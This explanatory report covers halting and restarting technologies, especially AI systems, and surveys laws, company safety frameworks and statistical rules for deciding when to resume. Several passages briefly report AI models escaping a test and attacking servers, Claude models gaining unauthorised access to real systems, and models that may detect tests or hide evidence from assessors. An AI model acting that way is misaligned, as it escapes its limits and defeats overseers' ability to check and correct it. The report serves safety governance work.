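# Restarting Halted Technologies and Learning from Past Halts

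## What happens between a halt and a restart

When a technology harms people, or looks likely to, someone can stop it. Regulators ground aircraft, manufacturers withdraw medicines, exchanges suspend trading, and AI developers take models offline or interrupt their training. Many of these halts are temporary, and a person or an institution eventually has to decide whether to restart the technology, on what evidence and within what limits.

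A halt stops the use, release or training of a technology because of harm or feared harm. Unlike a permanent ban, it is followed by a review. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions interrupt dangerous systems, describes how the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete the face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent, which left nothing to restart. A halt also differs from a fix applied while the system keeps running. When the US road-safety regulator recalled two million Teslas in 2023 over their Autosteer feature, the cars received a software update over the air and stayed on the road.

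In practice, it is not always clear what counts as a halt. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid is banned from using facial recognition in its stores for five years, so the ban is not permanent, but its length does not depend on any repair. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies real responses to AI incidents, has a category for withdrawing or disabling a system or feature. One of its examples is OpenAI changing how ChatGPT answers people in distress and adding reminders to take breaks, which most people would call a repair to a product still in service. Any count of halts therefore depends on the definition used.

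### Circuit breakers

The event or measurement that causes a halt is its trigger. Often a person notices the trigger and decides what to do about it. A circuit breaker is a rule or mechanism that halts an activity when the activity meets a preset condition, so people make the decision in advance. The term comes from electrical engineering, where a breaker cuts the current once it exceeds what the wiring can safely carry. A breaker can be reset after it trips, whereas a fuse has to be replaced. The New York Stock Exchange adopted the idea in January 1988, after the crash of the previous October, with rules that pause trading or close the market early. An activation is a single instance of a breaker tripping or of someone using a power to halt.

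Anyone can reset an electrical breaker without finding the fault, and usually the worst result is that it trips again, so this is a tolerable way to test a repair to a kitchen circuit. But restarting a halted medical product without finding the fault would mean testing it on patients.

AI companies have begun to build breakers of their own. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked another company's servers, OpenAI brought in monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying model activity. If staff cannot resolve the alert in that window, Fortune (2026) reported, an automatic pause follows. A finer set of triggers appears in *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems. There, a completed harm in a high-consequence use stops the system pending review. Repeated near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but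 did not, call for repair. A pile of alerts too large for the reviewers to read is itself grounds for escalation, because nobody is monitoring a signal that nobody has looked at. (The training method in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which alters a language model's internal representations of harmful content so that it does not go on to produce harmful answers, shares the name but is a different thing.)

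### The stages of a recovery

In an invented case, a hospital group runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions about their medicines. One evening it tells a parent to give a toddler an adult dose of paracetamol. The parent checks with a pharmacist, who catches the mistake, and the group takes the chatbot offline that night.

A full recovery has seven stages: detection, halt, investigation, corrective action, verification, conditional return, and monitoring after the return. Perez draws the first six from the grounding of aircraft. Computer-security teams have long used a shorter list: detection and analysis, containment, eradication, and recovery. Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) maps AI incidents onto that list. The order of stages can vary. *R-BED* puts reproducing a failure before containing it, which suits a fault found in a laboratory better than one already reaching patients.

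At the detection stage, someone decides whether a signal is real and serious enough to act on. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response plan for advanced AI models, sorts alerts into real incidents, authorised activity that looks like an incident (such as a security test), and false alarms. Mistakes at this stage can be fatal. In 2014, alarms at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, showed high pressure in the equipment, but staff attributed it to a familiar, harmless fault. Four workers died in the release of toxic gas. AI developers make the same kind of error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, which kept the tasks in use for too long. In the hospital, the pharmacist might have assumed that the parent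 had misread the screen.

A halt can be partial or complete. O'Brien and colleagues describe options that range from blocking particular users, to limiting how often people can use a model, to disabling features, forbidding certain uses or shutting the model down. The hospital could block questions about doses and leave the rest running. It also has to give patients somewhere else to turn, such as a staffed telephone line.

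A halt can fail because it is incomplete. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public accounts of trouble with AI coding agents, includes a scheduled task that kept running after reaching its cap and a "Continue" button that replayed the step that had just failed. A halt can also leave a system in a dangerous state. In July 2013 a crew parked an oil train for the night on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and set too few hand brakes. When a locomotive caught fire, firefighters followed railway instructions and shut it down, which cut off the air supply to the remaining brakes. The train rolled into the town and killed forty-seven people.

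Investigators then have to establish what went wrong. The chatbot may have made a reasoning error, read an outdated drug table, or confused pounds with kilograms in the parent's message, and each cause needs a different repair. Perez notes that cutting the power to an AI system may destroy the logs that investigators need. The people who understand the system best also tend to work for the company that wants it back in service. Going by some precedents, investigators don't have to learn everything before a restart. The US aviation regulator required proof that the known danger was gone before the Boeing 737 MAX could return to service, but it did not require the accident investigations to be finished.

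Corrective action is a change to the technology, its users' training or its permitted use, made to remove the cause of the halt. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish it from containment, which only limits the spread of the damage. In the hospital's case, blocking dosing questions is containment, while correcting the drug table might fix the problem. A repair can remove a symptom but leave the cause, or introduce a new fault. For example, a chatbot retrained to be cautious about doses might refuse to tell a worried patient the maximum safe dose. When no adequate repair exists, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer consider alternatives such as retiring the model.

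The hospital needs restart conditions before it brings the chatbot back. A restart condition is something that must be true, or that someone must show, before a halted technology may run again. Verification means checking, by test, inspection or review, that the condition holds. *R-BED* requires that for high-consequence uses, people other than those who made a fix verify it, and that a proposed fix not count as verified.

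Independent testers still face the harder problem of knowing what to test for. After incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misconduct that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it saw, including a deliberately broken hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Such a test can show that a known failure no longer occurs, but it is much weaker evidence that there are no other failures as serious. Anthropic says it is still difficult to find the most worrying behaviour before release.

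A safety case can organize the results of verification into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the chatbot, the top claim might be that it can answer adults' questions about common medicines without giving a dangerous dose. Narrower claims would support it, each with its test results: the drug table is current, the system converts units correctly, and it passes children's questions to a pharmacist. This format makes claims without evidence easy to spot. The safety case must also include the residual risk, the risk that remains after the corrective action, which someone then has to accept or refuse.

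Conditional return is the decision to let the system run again within limits. It often takes the form of a staged return, in which use widens only after the previous step has gone well. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in continuous compliance, lays out such a path for suspended systems. At first, people confirm every consequential output before it takes effect. The system then runs a trial under full human oversight, for a set period and a set list of tasks. The cause and the repair must then be audited before the system regains its permission, and a system whose permission was revoked outright also needs new certification. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) presents a similar idea for factories hit by ransomware, in which managers ask which limited production the plant can support now and what evidence justifies starting it.

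Restarting in small steps protects people, but small trials are poor at revealing rare faults. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions and the repair did nothing. A trial of 1,000 questions would still have about a 90% chance of producing no dangerous answers (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). The hospital would need about 30,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A first month without a dangerous answer in one clinic is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, unless the hospital also deliberately tests the chatbot with the kind of question that caused the trouble.

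After a system returns to use, someone has to keep monitoring it and decide whether to widen its use, hold it at the current level or halt it again. Attention tends to fade at this point, as the team that handled the crisis goes back to other work. To counter this, *R-BED* sets an expiry date on each permission to run and keeps an incident open until it has led to at least one change in how evaluators test the system. O'Brien and colleagues also want a review of why the original risk assessment missed the problem. The findings belong in an incident record, a stored account of a harm, near miss or halt that others can learn from.

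### Who orders a halt, and what it stops

Perez comes closest to counting who halts AI systems. He had two language models independently classify 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near harms involving AI, and kept the 1,213 in which AI was central. In about 80% of them, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, private organisations such as developers ordered 76, public authorities 58 and courts 41. Infrastructure providers, such as the cloud companies and platforms that a system runs on, accounted for 34, and automatic cut-offs inside the system for 32. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of cases before Perez resolved their differences. The figure for automatic cut-offs is probably too low, because a cut-off that acts early enough to prevent harm seldom makes the news.

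Who can lift a halt usually depends on who or what imposed it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts, and needed nobody's permission to bring it back. If an agency suspends a company's permit, as California did with Pony.ai's permit for driverless testing in 2021, the company has to satisfy the agency before it can restart. A court order stays in force until a court changes it. A cloud provider that cut off access may restore it without knowing much about the repair, and a halt imposed by an automatic rule may expire after a fixed time. A halt can also have more than one source. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew the models for everyone because it couldn't sort users by nationality.

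Halts also differ in what they stop. The narrowest disable one feature, such as the chatbot's dosing answers, while wider ones withdraw a whole product from its users. Others stop work inside the developer. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with an unreleased model, Astra, wherever that work didn't meet stricter security controls. The same month, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a halt to training itself. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic also paused some of its training that summer to gain time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments in which it runs models.

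Customers don't notice when a training run stops, so outsiders learn of internal halts only if the company tells them. Anthropic interrupted its own development twice in early 2026 and, as Perez points out, disclosed neither at the time.

### Restarting too early and too late

Restarting too early and waiting too long can both do harm. If the hospital brings the chatbot back too early, another child may get a dangerous dose. The harm falls first on patients, who had no part in the decision, and only later on the hospital, through lawsuits and lost trust. If the hospital waits too long, people who would have used a sound chatbot at three in the morning have to guess or ask a worse one. The operator, its workers and its suppliers also lose income in the meantime. After the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, rigs left the region and two drilling companies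 later went bankrupt.

A premature restart is also easier to recognize than a late one, because it leads to a second accident, whereas nobody can observe the harm that a working system would have prevented while it was shut down. An official who fears blame therefore has reason to wait. A company loses revenue every day and has reason to hurry, especially if its rivals are still selling or its contracts promise a minimum of uninterrupted service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing exceptions into such contracts so that a developer is not pressured to redeploy a dangerous model.

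How cautious to be about a restart depends on the worst plausible outcome. For a model that has shown it could cause a catastrophe, O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar and, ideally, outside testers, which means accepting a good deal of needless delay. The hospital's choice is more finely balanced, because restarting too early and restarting too late both harm patients. Caution also has a drawback that *ARC-2* identifies, which is that operators who expect every suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide faults instead of correcting them. Detecting faults therefore depends partly on operators having a credible way to restart.

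### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on this decision, each with its own weaknesses. Laws and company policies show what people must do or have promised to do, but not whether they do it. For AI, many of these rules do not yet exist. NIST's *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US standards institute, lists advice on responding to AI misuse and malfunction among the work the institute plans to start. Formal models can derive the best time to resume from stated assumptions about costs and probabilities, but the result is unreliable if those assumptions are wrong. Case reports describe one halt in detail but do not show how typical it was. Statistics on many halts can show that, but the most dangerous products tend to stay halted longest, so further accidents after a long halt do not prove that waiting was useless. Incident records cover many more events, but only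 those that somebody noticed and reported. Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause, but most take place in simulations or on a far smaller scale than the systems being considered for restart.

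## What laws and company policies require before a restart

A good rule on halting a technology would make clear to the halted developer and the public who may lift the halt and what that person must see first. Most rules written for AI so far make neither clear.

### Forty instruments, seven binding duties

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies for rules on stopping. He chose instruments meant mainly to govern AI systems or services, and added the technical standards and corporate frameworks that operate alongside them. The forty documents come from the United States, the European Union, China, Korea and Vietnam, from international bodies such as the OECD, and from developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that forbid a kind of output, such as intimate deepfakes.

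A provision counted as a binding stop requirement if it let a public authority order a halt, required a private party to carry one out, or required developers to build in the capacity to halt. Seven instruments qualified: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese measures (on generative AI and on human-like chatbots) and two Korean framework acts. Only the EU's act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean act provide for halting an AI system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, stopping a flow of illegal content or ending a customer's licence.

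The figure of seven in forty depends partly on what counts as an entry. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that all address the same problem, a user in distress, and none contains a stop requirement. Counting them as one entry would make the figure seven in twenty-eight. The survey's exclusions matter more for restarts. Texas law, for instance, requires a state department to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization of a driverless vehicle that is not in safe condition, but the survey excludes vehicle codes. A company that runs driverless cars may therefore face clearer rules on restarting than one that runs a chatbot.

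Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully provides for how people should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when operation may resume. Coordination is hardest for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with other software. He lists six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. Different companies often control these places. If a cloud company shuts down the agent's program, somebody can start it again on another server, and instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. No instrument in the survey provides for a halt at several places at once. Anyone restarting an agent would need to know which parts had stopped and which tasks remained unfinished.

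The closest rule on preservation now in force is Chinese. Measures that took effect in July 2026 require providers of human-like chatbots to store the relevant records if they limit or stop their service because of a major security threat.

A few laws give some indication of what a restart would require. In Vietnam, after a serious incident, the responsible state agency can require a temporary suspension, a recall or a reassessment of the system. Reassessment would be a natural way to verify a system before a restart, but the law lists it as an alternative to suspension, not as a condition for ending one. China's 2023 measures let regulators suspend a service whose provider refuses to make corrections, so the provider presumably has to make them before the service can resume. In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a developer or provider to activate an emergency shutdown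 to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Perez doubts that a power spread across a whole government, with no dedicated institution, could work in an emergency. The same arrangement could leave a developer unsure whose permission it needed to restart.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives several parties the power to halt AI systems. Its main halting provisions apply to high-risk systems, a category that includes many uses in areas such as employment and education. The Act calls the party that supplies a system the provider and the party that uses it the deployer. The Act sets no procedure for return, so the last column below gives the condition for return that each provision's wording implies.

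| Provision | Who halts the system, and why | Implied condition for return |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | A person overseeing the system uses a "stop" button or similar procedure | None |
| Article 20 | The provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act, and corrects, disables, withdraws or recalls it | The system conforms to the Act |
| Article 26(5) | The deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, and suspends its use | None |
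| Article 79 | A national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act | The system complies |
| Article 82 | A national authority finds that a compliant system is still a risk | The system "no longer presents that risk" |
| Article 93 | The European Commission requires the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | None |

Compliance is the most usable of these conditions, because an authority can check a system against the Act's other duties. Under Article 79, the operator has at most 15 working days to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it. If the operator fails to act, the authority must intervene. But a system can comply with the law and still be dangerous, and Article 82 covers those cases. Every system carries some residual risk, and Article 82 sets no acceptable level, so the authority has to decide how much to accept.

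Article 14 has a similar gap. The stop button must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state", but the Act doesn't define that phrase, and no public authority has the power to press the button.

If the hospital group's chatbot counted as high-risk, Article 26 would require the hospital to suspend it and notify the provider and the authority when the hospital suspected a danger. The hospital would rely heavily on the provider's account of the repair to decide when to resume, because deployers cannot inspect the model themselves. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the testing and validation records that providers must already compile. He also notes that legal responsibility can move away from the people who can make a repair. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider, while the company that trained the underlying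 model keeps only limited duties to help.

A company that defies the Commission over a general-purpose model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also commit to withhold, withdraw or recall a model when they find its systemic risks unacceptable. Each signatory judges its own model, so it presumably also decides when the risks have become acceptable again.

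Many of these duties do not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Articles 14, 20 and 26 contain such duties. The authorities' powers take effect on a different schedule. Perez gives August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 82, and Article 79 belongs to the same chapter of the Act. Authorities may therefore hold powers over high-risk systems for a time before the providers owe the main duties.

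### Proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no law on stopping AI systems. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. It would require developers above set levels of computing power and revenue to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut it down. After an incident that meets the bill's definition, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, from slowing the system to shutting it down. The bill would also require the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and operating data to be preserved, so that investigators could examine them and the developer could repair the model.

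Under the bill, a developer could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours, receive a decision within five days, and seek review in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force during the reconsideration. As Perez notes, the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming. The appeal suits a developer that thinks the order was a mistake, but one that accepts the order and repairs its model would depend on the Secretary's discretion to resume.

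S.B. 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to describe in advance the conditions for a full shutdown and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The clearest rule for ending a halt, rather than starting one, was in the PAUSE Act, another earlier bill that California did not enact, and it applied only to individual conversations. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had read the exchange in context and decided what to do. Perez objects that the moderator would have worked for the chatbot's operator, but no law in his survey is as specific about what must happen before a restart.

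To control the pace of AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories and for capability checkpoints, which are levels that laboratories would agree not to pass until they had met stated conditions. Anthropic and OpenAI committed by contract to host evaluators, but no law required them to. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

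A waiting period ends on a set date, regardless of what anyone has learned by then. This makes it easy to enforce and hard to dispute, but it improves safety only if testers use the time well. A power to block training needs criteria for lifting the block, and much would depend on who wrote them.

Perez proposes an emergency law that would let the agency overseeing an AI system order infrastructure companies, such as those that rent out computing power or host models, to interrupt specified activity to avert serious, imminent harm. Each order would state its reasons, the conditions for resumption and who may certify that the developer has met them. It would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary, and those affected could get a prompt review.

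An expiry date protects companies from a halt that continues only because nobody has acted to end it. But it might also let a dangerous system return because an agency missed a deadline or could not assemble its evidence in time. Some researchers have proposed the opposite default, in which AI chips would stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator kept renewing their authorization, so the system would stay off if the authorities were slow. Perez also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum service whenever an AI system is down, which would reduce the pressure to restart early.

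### Company frameworks

Researchers were writing about recovery before most of these laws existed. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues published a non-binding "deployment corrections" framework with four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. Decisions about restoring a model fell under the last stage.

After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies published safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

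One proposal is for each company to commit to pausing development or deployment if it cannot achieve the safeguards its own thresholds require, and to stay paused until it has them. Most company frameworks instead use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing, and it is unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so a company's bar for restarting could drop whenever a competitor lowered its own.

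These scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The criteria also follow a risk-management framework that Stelling's co-author Siméon Campos had helped to write, so a company with a different approach could score badly for that reason alone. The wording of a commitment still matters legally, because a Californian law, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework. It would be hard to prove that a company had broken a promise only to "consider" a pause.

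Several companies have since revised their frameworks, but the newer versions Perez read add little about restarts. Anthropic's July 2026 policy commits it to delay development and deployment "as needed" in two of three scenarios about what its competitors are doing. Google DeepMind decides before release whether a model's residual risk is acceptable, and would withhold the model if it judged the risk unacceptable. Neither policy covers stopping a model already in use, so restarting one isn't covered either.

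OpenAI goes further by attaching a halt to a named level of capability. Its *Preparedness Framework* concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. When a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this lets work resume once OpenAI has specified the safeguards, even if they are not yet in place. OpenAI's summary of the framework is stricter and requires a Critical system to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks during development. OpenAI wrote the standard and also decides whether it has met it and can lift the halt. An internal group of safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's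 leadership makes the decision.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before starting or continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and a scoring system rewards success. The requirement would therefore apply to restarting a paused run, such as the one OpenAI put on hold in 2026 while it checked its safeguards. OpenAI aspires for the documentation to amount to a safety case, but accepts that safety cases are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

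The procedure is more demanding than anything in the older framework. According to 卜's report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation must cover three layers of protection: training the model to behave well, containing it in secure test environments, and monitoring it in real time. A colleague who did not help write the safety case then looks for weaknesses in it and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Besides an automatic pause for unanswered alerts, the guidelines require a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case. After a serious incident, OpenAI would investigate the cause with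 experiments on the training process and publish its conclusions. As of September, the company was still putting these guidelines into practice.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes a restart harder to approve than to block. The added protection depends on whether the reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 30% chance of passing a flawed safety case. If they judge independently, all three will pass it about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they rely on the same test results and feel the same commercial pressure, the figure could be close to 30%. The dissent report should help because its author is assigned to disagree, but that person also works for OpenAI. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case and give auditors enough access to check its claims, but the company's own leaders hold the vetoes.

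### Is "adequate safeguards" a circular condition?

A rule that lets a system resume "when safeguards are adequate" sets no standard unless something else defines "adequate". OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" has this problem, and so does the word "acceptable" in the European code of practice. The circularity predates AI. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that in safety engineering, a system counts as acceptably safe if using it does not pose an unacceptable risk of harm.

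Engineers can use that definition because they make it specific: they draw a boundary around the system, name the conditions in which they vouch for it, and usually exclude deliberate attacks. Long doubts that these methods carry over easily to highly capable AI, where applying them raises unsolved scientific questions.

Vague standards can also work when someone independent applies them. Courts have long judged whether people took "reasonable care" without a numerical threshold. A judge has no stake in the outcome, hears both sides and gives reasons that guide later cases. Under most company frameworks, the company that wants to restart decides what is adequate, and outsiders may never see its reasons. The circularity objection is therefore strongest against rules that leave the standard undefined and also let the developer judge whether it has met that standard.

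Companies can fairly reply that fixed numbers would soon be out of date or invite gaming. Stelling and colleagues accept part of this, since new methods of attack can make old safeguards insufficient even if the model has not changed. The model may also game the tests. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 reports, call for tracking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Such a model could pass a fixed test without being safe. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that future systems might do much of the research behind a risk assessment and also be able to obscure evidence. Its remedy is "very high evidentiary standards", which Perez considers a poor defence against a system that can hide the evidence.

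But this reply is an objection to numbers that nobody may revise, and adequacy can be defined without them. Stelling and colleagues favour a method from earlier work by Campos and others. A company first sets its risk tolerance, which is the highest probability it will accept of a harm of a given severity. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measurable sign that its safeguards work, and sets a pair of thresholds, one for each. If the danger reaches its threshold before the safeguards reach theirs, the company pauses development or deployment until they do.

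The hospital could apply this to its chatbot. Suppose it will accept one dangerous answer per million questions, and the unrepaired chatbot gives 100. A new filter is adequate if it stops at least 99% of the dangerous answers. If more parents start using the service and the rate rises to 500 per million, the filter has to stop 99.8% of them to meet the same tolerance. The hospital could still choose too lax a tolerance or test the filter on easy questions, but outsiders could see the figures and object to them.

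Catastrophic risks are much harder to calculate because nobody has a reliable rate to start from. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Combining the best practices from across the industry raised the score for risk analysis and evaluation to only 39%, the lowest of the four areas they assessed. They suggest that some of the necessary methods may still be under development.

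Government could supply the missing definition. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each level, much as the US government already does for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Independent examiners working inside the companies would check the safeguards, and a halted model could return once they confirmed that it had the safeguards required for its level. Developers would no longer set the definition themselves, but the agencies would face the same shortage of reliable methods and have only six months to overcome it. Britain is moving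 more cautiously. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), its AI Security Institute offers to help develop shared practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not seek to impose requirements.

Critics of safety cases doubt that better definitions will arrive soon enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore make unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let work continue, and might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover prefers limits that don't require judging whether a particular model is safe, such as a six-month delay before developers may use a new model for AI research, or a cap on the computing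 power they use for that research.

Limits like these avoid the circularity because anyone with access to the records can check a date or a spending total. But they apply regardless of a model's risk, so a harmless model has to wait as long as a dangerous one, which may be no safer after six months. Westover presents them as a stopgap. In the longer run, he would attempt an international ban on AI until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Someone would still have to decide when that science was good enough.

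## Formal models of when to resume

Formal models quantify the losses from restarting too early and from waiting too long, and are used to calculate when restarting becomes the better choice given the uncertainty.

### The break-even rule

The simplest model has one fault, one repair and one decision. Call the probability that the fault remains p. Restarting gains an amount B if the fault is gone and loses an amount L if it remains, while staying halted counts as zero. The expected value of restarting is (1 − p) × B − p × L, which is above zero when

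p < B / (B + L)

Suppose the hospital's chatbot would do 19 times as much harm if faulty as it would do good if sound, so that B is 1 and L is 19. The limit is then 1/20, or 5%, and the hospital should restart the chatbot once it is more than 95% confident in the repair. Only the ratio of the two amounts matters, so if the harm were 99 times the benefit, the limit would fall to 1%.

Doctors use the same arithmetic when deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study set in rural Burkina Faso, traces the idea to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write the threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), so a treatment that does nine times as much good as harm is worth giving whenever the probability of disease exceeds 10%. By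 the same formula, restarting the chatbot requires 95% confidence because its benefit is a nineteenth of its harm.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also tested whether people behave this way. They gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, a set of realistic cases, and fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm. But a model that also included intuition and regret predicted their choices better than the rule alone. Officials and managers who decide on restarts may well follow the rule only approximately too.

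The same rule applies to releasing an AI model. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives it with the harm of an unnecessary delay in place of B. A regulator that considers an unsafe release a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay should approve the model only when the odds that it is safe are at least 100 to 1.

### Learning from clean trials

To apply the rule, the hospital needs an estimate of p and a way to improve it. Suppose its engineers are 70% confident before any testing that the repair worked, so p starts at 30%. Suppose also that the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 1,000 questions if the fault remains, and never if the repair worked.

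If the fault remains, the chance of n clean answers in a row is 0.999^n, as long as the trials are independent, meaning that one result does not make the next more or less likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives

p = (0.3 × 0.999^n) / (0.3 × 0.999^n + 0.7)

After 1,000 clean trials, 0.999^n is about 0.37 and p is about 14%, so the hospital should wait. After 3,000 clean trials, 0.999^n is about 0.05 and p is about 2%, so it should resume. p falls below the 5% limit after about 2,100 clean trials. A single dangerous answer would show that the repair had failed.

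The number of trials depends heavily on the two assumptions. This table gives the approximate number of clean trials that would bring p below 5%:

| Starting confidence in the repair | Fault appears once in 1,000 uses | Fault appears once in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 70% | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| 90% | 750 | 7,500 |

An engineer who starts out confident needs much less evidence, which is a problem if the engineer also made the repair. Records of how often similar repairs have held could provide a more neutral starting figure, though these records have their own biases. Another option is to use a collection of starting beliefs instead of a single figure. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate the most pessimistic conclusion that any belief in such a collection supports.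 If the hospital's staff could agree only that the right figure lay between 50% and 90%, they would plan for 2,900 trials under this approach.

Clean trials are also less informative when a repair may have only partly worked. If the repair either halved the rate of dangerous answers or left it unchanged, there is still about a 9% chance after 3,000 clean trials that it changed nothing. Kaur calculates that 520 clean trials, about the number in a widely used safety benchmark, would reduce the odds of an unchanged rate by less than a quarter.

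### The rule of three

People can dispute the 70% starting belief. The rule of three does without it by asking a narrower question, which is what failure rates a run of clean trials can exclude. If the true rate is r, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − r)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence excludes every rate that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The boundary is where (1 − r)^n = 0.05, or, in logarithms, n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so

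r ≈ 3 / n

The rule dates from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under it, 300 clean trials exclude only failure rates above 1%. *R-BED* gives the exact figures as 29 clean trials to exclude rates above 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials. If the hospital will tolerate one dangerous answer per million, it needs about three million clean trials to show it has met that limit.

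Existing safety tests for AI are far smaller. The eight test suites that Kaur examined contain between 250 and 2,100 questions, so a perfect score on the largest would rule out only rates of dangerous answers above 0.14%. At 10,000 questions a month, that rate would produce 14 dangerous answers a month. Kaur concludes that such suites can support useful claims about common failures but fall far short for rare, catastrophic ones.

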